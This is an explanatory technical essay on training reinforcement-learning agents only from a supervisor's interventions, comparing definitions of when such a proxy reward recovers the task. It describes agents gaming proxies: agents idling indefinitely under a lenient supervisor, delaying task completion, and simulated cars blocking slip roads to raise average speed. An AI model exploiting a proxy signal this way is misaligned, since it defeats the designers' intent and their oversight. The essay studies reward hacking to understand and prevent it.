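# When does rewarding an agent for avoiding human intervention teach it the intended task?

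## Learning from a supervisor who steps in

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as the software that steers a robot or a car, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In a video game the score can serve as the reward. For most physical work somebody has to write the reward in code, and good driving is hard to define that way. But a person watching the machine can often tell that it is going wrong, and such a person is usually already there when engineers test a robot or a self-driving car.

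An agent can be trained using only the supervisor's decisions about when to step in. It receives a non-intervention reward of 1 for each step on which the supervisor does not intervene and 0 otherwise, so it learns to act in ways that make the supervisor intervene less. The agent never observes the task reward, which expresses what the designers want. It can therefore become very good at collecting the non-intervention reward without necessarily doing well on the task.

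### States, values and visits

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which contains everything relevant to what happens next, and it chooses an action a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

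Two functions describe how good a policy is. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following π:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, π ]

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V^π(s′) ], where s′ is the next state.

V⋆ and Q⋆ stand for the same quantities under the best possible policy. Subtracting one from the other gives the value gap, the return lost by taking one action instead of the best one and behaving well ever after:

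value gap of a in s = V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a)

When the comparison is with a particular reference policy instead of the best one, V^ref and Q^ref replace V⋆ and Q⋆. The gap can then be negative, since the agent may do better than the reference.

The last definition concerns where a policy spends its time. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, use the visitation distribution, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

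d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a | π)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the reward of its pair, summing, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the policy's expected return. The same sum works for anything that happens step by step, including interventions, so we can compare a policy's task return and its rate of intervention using the same shares.

### Takeovers and emergency stops

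The intervention rule φ(s, a) models the supervisor as a probability of stepping in when the agent takes action a in state s. This is an idealisation, because a person with slow reactions responds to what happened a second ago. Pronovost and colleagues use the rule in their theory but include reaction delays in their experiments for this reason.

Interventions come in two kinds. In a takeover, the supervisor controls the agent for some steps and then hands control back, as a safety driver does when steering a car back into its lane. An emergency stop only ends the episode. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) studied emergency stops as a way to spare an agent useless exploration. They had "large red buttons" in mind, which they thought were more natural for human operators than other kinds of feedback, and perhaps less noisy. Their agent still received a task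 reward, and when the supervisor pressed the button, it lost whatever reward it might have earned in the rest of the episode.

A takeover gives the learner more information than an emergency stop, because it includes a short demonstration of what the supervisor would do. A stop shows that something was wrong but not what to do instead. It is easier for the supervisor, though, because it requires no skill at the controls.

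A takeover involves two policies that can differ. The reference policy is the behaviour the supervisor judges the agent against. The expert policy is how the supervisor behaves after taking control, and it may be much worse. For example, a supervisor who is clumsy at operating a robot arm by remote control can still see when the arm is about to miss.

### Copying the correction

The older way to use a supervisor is imitation. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the designers record an expert at work and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Once the policy is running, a small mistake can take it into a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes further mistakes. According to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a policy that errs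 with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it runs for T steps. If ε is 1 per cent and T is 100, the worst case is a mistake on every step.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples where the learner actually goes:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the expert which action was right in each of those states.
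3. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole, and repeat.

The learned policy's extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, linearly in T rather than quadratically. Here ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards, which is an upper bound on the value gap, measured in costs instead of rewards. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weaker when a single mistake can ruin the episode than when mistakes are easy to recover from.

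DAgger works better when the expert is a computer program than when it is a person. A human expert has to give the right steering angle for a car they aren't steering, without feeling the result. Some versions pass control back and forth at random, which feels to the driver like a lag in the controls. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to take over. The person watches, takes the wheel when they judge that the car has entered an unsafe region, drives it back to safety without interruption, and then returns control. The training data consist of an initial set of ordinary demonstrations plus the person's actions during these recoveries. In a simulation where a car had to weave between stationary vehicles, the car learned faster and more steadily with this method than with either DAgger or behavioural cloning.

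The learner still copies the correction, though, and that can be a poor lesson. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Braking hard may well be right when an obstacle is two metres ahead, but the mistake came earlier, when the car approached too fast or failed to change lane. No corrective example covers that moment, because the human was not yet in control. A policy that copied the corrections faithfully would keep getting into the same situations and then brake hard.

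### Using only the timing

RLIF, which stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, drops the requirement that the correction be worth copying. Luo and colleagues observe that it is often easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well, so they take their training signal from the moment at which the supervisor steps in. There is recent evidence for the premise that people correct badly, since Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found the corrections of their human participants often suboptimal. The method runs as follows:

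1. Start with a policy and, optionally, a small stock of earlier data.
2. Let the policy act while the supervisor watches.
3. If the supervisor steps in at step t, label the agent's previous step, t − 1, with a reward of −1. Label a step with 0 if no intervention follows it.
4. The supervisor may keep control for a few steps before releasing it.
5. Add every step to the dataset, including the uneventful ones.
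6. Train the policy on the whole dataset by reinforcement learning, with these labels as the only reward, and return to step 2.

The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, because the dataset contains actions chosen by earlier versions of the agent and by the supervisor. Luo and colleagues use an existing off-policy algorithm, RLPD, and change only the labels.

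In the braking example, suppose the driver brakes at step 10 because the car was going too fast at step 0, and the intervention was unavoidable after that. Step 9 gets the label −1. The recursion for Q carries that penalty backwards, multiplying it by 0.99 at each step, so continuing to speed at step 0 has a value of −0.99⁹, or about −0.91. Slowing down at step 0 leads to no intervention and has a value of 0. Given enough data on both choices, the learner comes to prefer slowing down, even though nobody demonstrated it. The driver's braking is also in the dataset, but the learner doesn't have to imitate it.

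Luo and colleagues use rewards of 1 and 0 in their theory instead of 0 and −1. When γ = 0.99 and the process never ends, adding 1 to every step raises every policy's return by 100, so both versions rank policies identically. The ranking is also the same if an intervention ends the episode, because the return on one scale is then a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant. The rankings can differ when episodes end for another reason, such as the agent finishing the job. With rewards of 1 and 0, an agent that can avoid interventions then has a reason to delay finishing, because finishing ends its rewards, whereas with 0 and −1 it loses nothing by finishing.

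RLIF still relies on the supervisor, but where DAgger needs one who acts well, RLIF needs one whose decisions about when to step in track how badly the agent is doing. Under a specific version of that assumption, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much task return the learned policy can lose. In their simulations, RLIF usually does better than DAgger and HG-DAgger, most clearly when the expert is poor.

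### Earlier uses of the signal

Successive papers on this idea have relied less on a task reward. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human watch an agent learn Atari games for about four and a half hours. The human blocked any action that would cause an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic, substituted a safe action and imposed a penalty. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over the blocking. The agent still learned the game from its score, and the interventions served only to keep it safe. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues taught a real car to follow a lane by rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took control. They noted that an agent with this reward may avoid difficult manoeuvres such as turning across traffic.

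Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) argued in *LaND* that a robot which succeeds in avoiding disengagement will thereby perform the desired task, without being given any description of it. Their small wheeled robot travelled along pavements while a person followed with a remote control and disengaged its autonomous control whenever it hit something or strayed into a street or driveway. They trained a neural network on 17.4 kilometres of this driving, including 1,926 disengagements, to predict which steering choices would lead to a disengagement. The robot then picked the choices with the lowest predicted risk. On new pavements it averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning.

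That result is good, but it supports the general claim less than it seems to. The robot was evaluated on distance before disengagement, which is close to the signal it was trained on. It also controlled only its heading. It could not stand still, which would have avoided disengagement perfectly, so the set-up ensured the forward motion that the training signal left out. Kendall's car did control its speed, and its designers added forward motion to the reward by hand.

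RLIF extended the signal to takeovers and to general-purpose reinforcement learning. More recent systems often use it as one of several components. *Res-HIL* (2026), for example, spreads the penalty over several steps before each intervention, because the human may be reacting to a mistake made before the last step. The last step still gets the largest share. *Res-HIL* also rewards the agent for completing the task and limits the penalties so that they do not outweigh that reward.

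### One state and four actions

An example with one state and four actions is enough to test most of the claims about this kind of training. On each step, the agent can work, work slowly, idle, or break something, and the discount factor is 0.99. Since the state never changes, no action has lasting consequences, and the agent's behaviour is described by how often it picks each action.

The best policy works on every step and is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Taking any other action once and then working forever is worth that action's reward plus 0.99 × 100 = 99. Idling once, for example, has an action value of 0 + 99 = 99 and a value gap of 100 − 99 = 1.

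| Action | Task reward | Action value Q⋆ | Value gap | Return if repeated forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Idle | 0 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Break | −5 | 94 | 6 | −500 |

The last two columns differ a great deal. An agent that idles once loses 1 out of 100, which a supervisor could reasonably let pass, but one that idles forever loses everything it could have earned. A value gap measures the loss from a single lapse followed by good behaviour, but a learner that finds a lapse nobody objects to has no reason not to repeat it.

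The agent sees none of the numbers in the table. It observes only whether the supervisor stepped in, and its training pushes it towards a policy π̃ that maximises the expected discounted non-intervention reward,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (1 − φ(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where each intervention counts simply as a mark against the step that provoked it. Several policies may tie for the maximum, and nothing in the signal favours one of them over another. With μ for the distribution of starting states, and V(μ) for the value averaged over it, the question is then: for which intervention rules φ is the lost task return, V⋆(μ) − V^π̃(μ), small for every such π̃?

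## What it means for the proxy to recover the task

When designers train an agent on one reward in place of the reward they care about, the substitute is a proxy. The non-intervention reward is a proxy for the task reward, and the designers hope that maximising it will recover the task. "Recover" can mean at least four different things. From the strongest to the weakest, the claims are:

1. The two rewards are equal: 1 − φ(s, a) = r(s, a) for every state and action.
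2. The two rewards rank all policies alike. One policy has a higher proxy return than another exactly when it has a higher task return.
3. Every policy that maximises the proxy is nearly optimal for the task.
4. Some policy that maximises the proxy is nearly optimal for the task.

Each claim implies the ones below it. The signal can't distinguish between policies that maximise it, so anyone who plans to deploy the agent needs all of those policies to be good at the intended task. Equal rewards, or even just equal rankings, would guarantee this, but neither is necessary.

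The table shows how much the claims differ by comparing four supervisors for the agent that can work, work slowly, idle or break something. The middle columns give the probability that the supervisor steps in.

| Supervisor | Work | Slow | Idle | Break | Policies that maximise the proxy | Their task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1 | Work always | 100 |
| Rule B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Work always | 100 |
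| Rule A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Any mix of Work, Slow and Idle | 0 to 100 |
| Rule C | 1/10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Any mix of Slow and Idle | 0 to 50 |

No supervisor can make the two rewards equal here, since the non-intervention reward never falls below 0 and Break has a task reward of −5. The proportional supervisor intervenes with probability equal to the value gap divided by 6, which gives the four actions non-intervention rewards of 1, 11/12, 5/6 and 0. These are the task rewards plus 5, divided by 6. Adding 5 and dividing by 6 doesn't change the order of the returns, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

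Under rule B, the supervisor stops everything except Work. The best policy is the only one that maximises the proxy, but the proxy doesn't preserve the task's ranking of the other policies. Always working slowly and always breaking things both have a proxy return of 0, while their task returns are 50 and −500. Under rule A, the supervisor stops only Break, as a supervisor with a tolerance of 1 would. Always working maximises the proxy, but so does always idling, so only the weakest claim holds. Under rule C, the supervisor always stops Break and also stops Work one time in ten, perhaps because fast work looks alarming from a distance. Even the weakest claim then fails, because an agent that avoids all intervention can do no better than always working slowly, which earns half the available task return.

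### Reward hacking

The claim about rankings has a close relative in the literature on reward hacking, the name researchers give to high scores on a proxy that come with poor results on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

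where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition forbids reversals but allows ties, so a proxy could in principle be coarser than the task and still be unhackable. That sounds like a fair description of a sensible supervisor, who overlooks many differences but never gets one backwards.

Rule A fits the description as long as the agent must choose one action and repeat it forever. The four possible proxy returns are then 100, 100, 100 and 0, the task returns are 100, 50, 0 and −500, and no pair is reversed. But an agent that can vary its actions might work nine times in ten and break something the tenth time, which gives a proxy return of 90 and a task return of 40. An agent that always idles has a proxy return of 100 and a task return of 0. The idle agent therefore ranks higher under the proxy but lower under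 the task reward, so rule A is hackable.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all policies in the same order, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. Return is a weighted sum over the visitation distribution, so each reward has one direction of change in behaviour that raises its return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change in behaviour raises one return while lowering the other, and an open set allows that change.

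The exception for constant rewards matters here, because a supervisor who never steps in produces one. Such a proxy is unhackable and also useless.

Limiting attention to policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the theorem. Suppose that, under rule B, one agent works 99 per cent of the time and otherwise breaks things, while another works 98 per cent of the time and otherwise works slowly. The first has the higher proxy return (99 against 98) but the lower task return (94 against 99). Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist if the agent is limited to finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes the policies at all ranks them in one order or its exact reverse, so no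 coarser ranking is possible. The finite result is little help for an agent with adjustable action probabilities, because infinitely many policies are open to it.

One reason to worry about hackability in this sense is that reinforcement learning often stops well short of the best policy, by a route nobody can predict. A guarantee that covers only the best policy may therefore not cover the agent that training produces. But Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high task return as evidence of hackability, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy. A hackable proxy also need not lead to hacking in practice.

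Both rules are hackable by this definition, but only rule A should put off a designer who can train to convergence. Under rule A, an agent can reach the maximum proxy return and still lose all the task return. Under rule B, an agent whose proxy return is x short of the maximum loses at most 6x in task return, because each step spent on something other than Work lowers task return by at most 6. The possible loss therefore shrinks to zero as training approaches the maximum.

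### How far apart two rewards are

Later work replaced the yes-or-no question with a measurement. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from an exact condition for two rewards to rank all policies alike. It must be possible to get from one to the other using three operations:

- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, which researchers call potential shaping;
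- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its average.

Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, because the added terms cancel along any path except for −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the policy.

In an example with a single state, potential shaping adds the same constant to every action, and the operation on next states changes nothing. A supervisor therefore preserves the ranking only if the probability of intervention is a baseline plus a fixed positive multiple of the value gap. The increase over that baseline must be exactly twelve times as large for Break as for Slow. People do not intervene in such exact proportions, so preserving the ranking is a poor target for this kind of training.

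To measure how far two rewards are from ranking policies alike, the STARC method first removes the differences that cannot affect the ranking. One way is to fix a policy π and replace each reward by its average over next states of r − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′). The method then rescales both rewards to the same size and takes the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance d limits the regret, meaning the task return lost. Suppose that training moves the agent from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ whose proxy return is at least as high. Then

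J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (highest task return − lowest task return) · d

for some constant U, where J is the task return. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for the worst-case regret to be small.

The four supervisors' rewards are defined on a single state, so with a uniformly random policy as the fixed one, the first step subtracts each reward's average over the four actions. Using Euclidean length for the remaining steps gives a distance from the task of 0 for the proportional supervisor, 0.15 for rule A, 0.24 for rule C and 1.05 for rule B. Exactly opposite rewards would be 2 apart. Rule B is therefore the furthest from the task even though its only maximiser is the best policy, and the rule that permits permanent idling is much closer.

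The measure is working as intended, but it has to cover every pair of policies, not only those that maximize the proxy. Under rule B, an agent could switch from always working slowly to always breaking things with no change in its proxy return, and lose 550 out of a possible range of 600. Under rule A, the worst such switch is from Work to Idle, which loses 100. A designer who expects training to stop at some arbitrary point might reasonably prefer rule A, but one who expects it to reach the maximum should prefer rule B.

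The two concerns are fairly well correlated on randomly generated problems. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small environments with 32 states and 4 actions, considering only the regret of optimal policies. One version of their distance had a correlation of 0.856 with that regret, against 0.778 for EPIC, an older measure. But intervention rules are not much like random rewards, because they tend to give exactly the same value to large groups of actions. These ties let a bad policy share the maximum with a good one.

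### Correlation with the task under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think the 2022 definition of hackability demands too much. They point out that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under some familiar pattern of behaviour. Their definition therefore requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this can happen with a policy that is optimal for it.

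Suppose that, under rule A, the base policy works 70 per cent of the time and takes each of the other actions 10 per cent of the time. The correlation is 0.98, which makes the proxy excellent by ordinary standards. The base policy has a task return of 25, but always idling also maximises the proxy and has a task return of 0, so the proxy is hackable. If the base policy instead works 60 per cent of the time and breaks things 20 per cent of the time, its task return drops to −35. Every policy that maximises the proxy then improves on it, so the same rule is no longer hackable. The definition tests whether the designers would have been better off keeping the base policy. This is a useful test for a prior policy learned from demonstrations, but it is less demanding than requiring a nearly optimal agent.

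Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee for policies that stay close to the base policy. Let J be the average reward per step under the visitation distribution, σ the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, and ρ the correlation. If a policy π takes only actions that the base policy sometimes takes in the same states, then

(task gain)/σ_task ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ],

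where each gain is the difference in J between π and the base policy, and χ² measures how far the visitation distribution of π has moved from that of the base policy. With the first of the two base policies, the bound guarantees that always working raises the task return by at least 39. (The true figure is 75.) For always idling it guarantees no improvement at all, although the proxy return is the same. The difference arises because the base policy often worked and seldom idled. If it had mostly idled, the guarantee would have favoured idling, so the extra information comes from the base policy and not from the supervisor.

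Their experiments show how much this can matter with a more ordinary proxy. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded autonomous cars for the average speed of all vehicles, although the true goal was short commutes. The cars learned to block the motorway's slip roads, which kept the main road moving while the other drivers waited indefinitely. The true return fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With a penalty on χ², it rose to −1,150 instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) both use the same definition.

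### The least-interrupted set

None of these definitions was made for interventions, and none looks directly at what the maximisers of an intervention signal have in common. Pronovost and colleagues do. They begin with the set of visitation distributions that an agent can actually produce. An agent cannot spend its time wherever it likes, since it has to travel to a state before it can act there. If T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in s, and μ is the distribution of starting states, every achievable distribution d satisfies

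Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

for every state s′. The left side is the share of time spent in s′, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. These equations are linear, and no share can be negative, so with finitely many states and actions the achievable distributions form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and sharp corners. For the agent with one state and four actions, d is just four shares that add up to 1. Its polytope is a tetrahedron, with one corner for each policy that repeats a single action.

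The rate of intervention is a weighted sum of the shares:

I(d) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The discounted non-intervention return is (1 − I(d))/(1 − γ), so maximising the proxy is the same as minimising I. All distributions with a given rate of intervention lie on one flat slice through the polytope, and lowering the rate moves the slice across it. The last part of the polytope that the slice touches is a face, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side. The distributions with the lowest achievable rate of intervention, called the least-interrupted set, therefore form a face of the polytope (Pronovost and colleagues, Proposition 1).

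Under rule A, the face is the triangle between Work, Slow and Idle. Under rule B, it is the single corner where the agent always works, and under rule C, it is the edge between Slow and Idle. Any mixture of two distributions in the face is also in the face, so it can never consist of two isolated solutions. The proposition assumes that the agent can adopt any stochastic policy. A neural network of limited size may be unable to represent some of these policies, in which case the geometry describes an ideal that training only approximates.

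In larger problems it helps to describe the set by actions instead of shares. Provided that some policy avoids intervention entirely, we can find the actions that remain as follows:

1. Strike out every action that has any chance of drawing an intervention.
2. Strike out every action that might lead to a state with no actions left.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that the least-interrupted policies are then exactly those that take only the remaining actions in the states they can still reach. The second step rules out speeding in the braking example, even though the driver intervened only later. But the signal gives no reason to prefer one remaining action over another.

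### Informativeness and its limits

A large least-interrupted set isn't necessarily a problem. If a robot can do its job equally well with its left or right arm, the supervisor has no reason to stop either, and it makes no difference which one the robot learns to use. What matters is how much the task return varies within the set. Pronovost and colleagues measure the informativeness of an intervention rule by this spread:

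spread = the largest value of Σₛ,ₐ [d(s, a) − d′(s, a)] r(s, a), for d and d′ in the least-interrupted set

A smaller spread means a more informative rule. The spread is a difference in reward per step, and dividing it by 1 − γ gives the difference in return. For γ = 0.99, rule A has a spread of 1 per step, or 100 in return. Rule C has a spread of 0.5 per step, or 50 in return, and rule B has a spread of 0.

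In a small simulated problem, designers can calculate the spread by linear programming. They first find the lowest achievable rate of intervention, then hold the rate there while maximising and minimising the task return. This calculation requires the task reward, which designers don't have when they resort to training from interventions. They can therefore use the spread to study kinds of supervisor in simulation, but they can't calculate it from a real supervisor's data.

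Proposition 4 in the same paper shows that if the spread is at most ε per step, every member of the least-interrupted set is ε-optimal relative to the best member of that set. This follows because no member can differ from the best one by more than the spread. The proposition doesn't cover policies outside the set, and the best policy for the task may be one of them.

Rule C, for example, is more informative than rule A by the measure of spread, even though it rules out the only policy that gets the job fully done. A supervisor who stopped every policy except Idle would be perfectly informative by this measure, because the set would contain one policy and the spread would be 0, but the agent would earn nothing.

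To find the loss against the true optimum, we have to add the part that the spread leaves out:

largest possible loss = (best task return overall − best task return in the set) + spread in task return

The term in brackets is the cost of excluding better policies. For the example, all in units of return:

| Supervisor | Least-interrupted set | Cost of exclusion | Spread | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
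| Rule A | Work, Slow, Idle and their mixtures | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule B | Work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule C | Slow, Idle and their mixtures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Stops all but Idle | Idle | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Even rare interventions can exclude a good policy. Under rule C the supervisor stops Work one time in ten, but one time in a thousand would give the same least-interrupted set, because Slow and Idle draw no interventions at all. The incentive to abandon Work would be much weaker, at 0.1 out of a proxy return of 100, and an agent with limited training might never respond to it. Accepting every policy within some margin of the lowest intervention rate would not help. Under the original rule C, the margin must be at least 0.1 interventions per step to include Work, and that also admits an agent that idles nine times in ten and breaks something the tenth time, with a task return of −50.

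The loss from exclusion is zero if at least one optimal policy for the task never triggers an intervention. Pronovost and colleagues mostly study supervisors who meet this condition because they know the optimal policy and intervene only when the agent departs from it. But they also simulate a lunar lander whose supervisor would have interrupted the expert's own flying. When the loss from exclusion is zero, the largest possible loss is the spread, which depends on how much worse than optimal an action must be before the supervisor intervenes.

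## Interventions triggered by a tolerance for lost value

Most supervisors let small mistakes pass. Luo and colleagues build their theory around such a supervisor, who steps in when the agent's action would lose more than a tolerance δ and otherwise usually leaves the agent alone. In their model, the probability of an intervention in state s is

- β, if Q^ref(s, π^exp(s)) > Q^ref(s, π(s)) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise

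Here π(s) is the agent's action, π^exp(s) is the expert policy's action, and Q^ref measures the value of both by the reference policy's standard. β describes how reliably the supervisor applies this standard. With β = 0.95, a typical value in the simulations, the supervisor misses 5 per cent of the unacceptable actions and intervenes on 5 per cent of the acceptable ones.

The theory also assumes that β is above 0.5, and that both the reference policy and the expert policy would pass the supervisor's test in every state. The main theorem then covers any policy π̃ that maximises the non-intervention reward:

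V⋆(μ) − V^π̃(μ) ≤ min{ V⋆(μ) − V^ref(μ), V⋆(μ) − V^exp(μ) } + δε/(1 − γ)

The first term is the shortfall of the reference policy or the expert policy, whichever is better. The second is the additional shortfall due to the tolerance. ε is the larger of two rates, the rate at which π̃ acts differently from the expert policy in the states π̃ visits and the same rate for the reference policy in the states it visits.

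The theorem, as stated, is false for the supervisor in the formula above, but a closely related result is true and has a short proof.

### A bound on the lost return

Suppose the supervisor judges the agent directly against the reference policy, so the expert's skill doesn't affect the decision to step in. The supervisor steps in with probability β if V^ref(s) − Q^ref(s, a) exceeds δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise.

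The proof rests on a standard identity, the performance difference lemma. Follow the agent along its path and, after each step, ask how much return the reference policy could still collect from there. The quantity

rₜ + γV^ref(sₜ₊₁) − V^ref(sₜ)

is what the agent gained or lost on step t, compared with handing over to the reference policy at once. Multiply it by γᵗ and add up all the steps. Each V^ref term cancels against the next one except the first, which leaves the agent's return minus V^ref(s₀). On average rₜ + γV^ref(sₜ₊₁) is just Q^ref(sₜ, aₜ), so

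V^ref(μ) − V^π(μ) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σₛ,ₐ d^π(s, a) [ V^ref(s) − Q^ref(s, a) ]

This equation is exact and holds for any two policies. To get the agent's total shortfall, average its value gap over states, weighted by how much time the agent itself spends in each, and divide by 1 − γ. If the reference is Work, an agent that always idles has a value gap of 1 on every step, so it loses 1/0.01 = 100.

The bound follows in four steps, for a reference policy that picks one definite action in each state:

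1. The reference policy's own action has a value gap of 0, so every state offers at least one acceptable action. An agent that always takes acceptable actions has an expected non-intervention reward of β per step, and no agent can do better, because β is larger than 1 − β.
2. Every policy that maximises the non-intervention reward therefore takes only acceptable actions in the states it visits.
3. Each of those actions has a value gap of at most δ, and the gap is 0 whenever the agent does what the reference policy would do. If the agent acts differently on a share ε of its steps, its average gap is at most δε.
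4. By the lemma, V^ref(μ) − V^π̃(μ) ≤ δε/(1 − γ).

Adding V⋆(μ) − V^ref(μ) to both sides gives the loss against the best possible policy. The agent's behavior in states it never reaches doesn't matter, because those states have no weight in the lemma.

No smaller bound holds in general. With Work as the reference and δ = 0.5, the supervisor never objects to Slow, whose value gap is exactly 0.5. An agent that always works slowly has ε = 1, so the bound is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the agent loses 50 of the 100 available. If it chooses at random between Work and Slow, ε falls to 0.5, and both the bound and the loss fall to 25.

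### How fine the supervisor's judgement has to be

If every task reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so none can lose more than that. The bound is therefore uninformative once δε reaches 1. For an agent that never does exactly what the reference policy would do, this happens at a tolerance of 1, which is 1 per cent of the value of a state worth 100. To guarantee that such an agent loses at most 10 out of 100, the supervisor must object to value gaps above 0.1, a thousandth of the state's value, which is probably finer than a person can judge.

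The requirement is so strict because the agent can repeat a tolerated lapse on every step. The bound amounts to the tolerance times ε/(1 − γ), which is the discounted number of steps on which the agent departs from the reference.

Tolerated losses add up to less in shorter tasks. Luo and colleagues limit their robot arm to 50 steps per attempt, which is about 39.5 steps after discounting at 0.99. If a success is worth 1 and nothing else earns a reward, a tolerance of 0.025 per step can add up to 0.99, nearly the whole value of a success. Roughly speaking, the arm could lower its chance of success by 2.5 percentage points at every step without exceeding the supervisor's tolerance.

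This is a worst case, and in many tasks the agent will do much better. For instance, if most acceptable steering angles are about equally good, the average value gap will be far below δ even when the agent rarely copies the reference exactly. The bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the tolerance and the frequency of disagreement.

The simulations didn't meet its requirements either. There Luo and colleagues mostly replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, in which an unacceptable action is one worth less than a fraction α of the expert's action, with α around 0.97. In a state worth 100, that is a tolerance of 3. If such a supervisor, with Work as both reference and expert, watched the agent that can work, work slowly, idle or break something, Idle would pass easily at 99, and only Break, at 94, would fail. In that example the relative rule excludes permanent idling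 only if α is larger than γ, and their discount factor was 0.99. (The relative rule also needs positive values. If the expert's action is worth −10, then 97 per cent of that is −9.7, and the supervisor would object to the expert's own action.)

The simulated agents still did well, so something other than this guarantee must explain the results. One possible explanation is their initial data, which included 10 to 50 trajectories from expert-level datasets, all labelled as free of intervention. Another is that, in these tasks, a walking robot that makes a poor step may soon fall over and lose much more than 3 per cent.

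### What fails when a premise fails

The first step of the proof assumes that the agent can take the reference policy's actions. Suppose a fault leaves the agent able only to idle or break things, while the supervisor still compares it with Work and has a tolerance of 0.5. Both actions are unacceptable and draw an intervention with probability β, so the agent has no reason to prefer idling. It can end up with a return of −500 when 0 was available. More generally, an agent that can't avoid every unacceptable action will minimise their discounted number, regardless of how much value each one loses. For example, it will choose one ruinous step over two slightly unacceptable ones close together.

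The supervisor must also judge value correctly. If each of the two values being compared can be wrong by as much as e, an action with a true gap of δ + 2e can pass, and the possible loss rises by 2e for every discounted step. A supervisor with a tolerance of 0.5 who thinks idling is worth 99.5 instead of 99 will let it pass. This error of about half a per cent raises the largest possible loss from 50 to 100, which removes the whole guarantee. In the simulations of Luo and colleagues, agents also generally did worse when the supervisor's value estimates came from a worse policy.

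A poor reference does harm even when the supervisor applies it without error. Suppose the reference is Slow, which is worth 50. Idling once and then working slowly is worth 0 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, so the value gap of Idle is now only 0.5, and a supervisor with a tolerance of 0.5 accepts it. An agent that always idles then loses 100, half from the reference and half from the tolerance. The supervisor also accepts Work, which has a gap of −0.5 because it is better than what the reference would do. The agent is therefore free to surpass the reference, but the signal gives it no incentive to.

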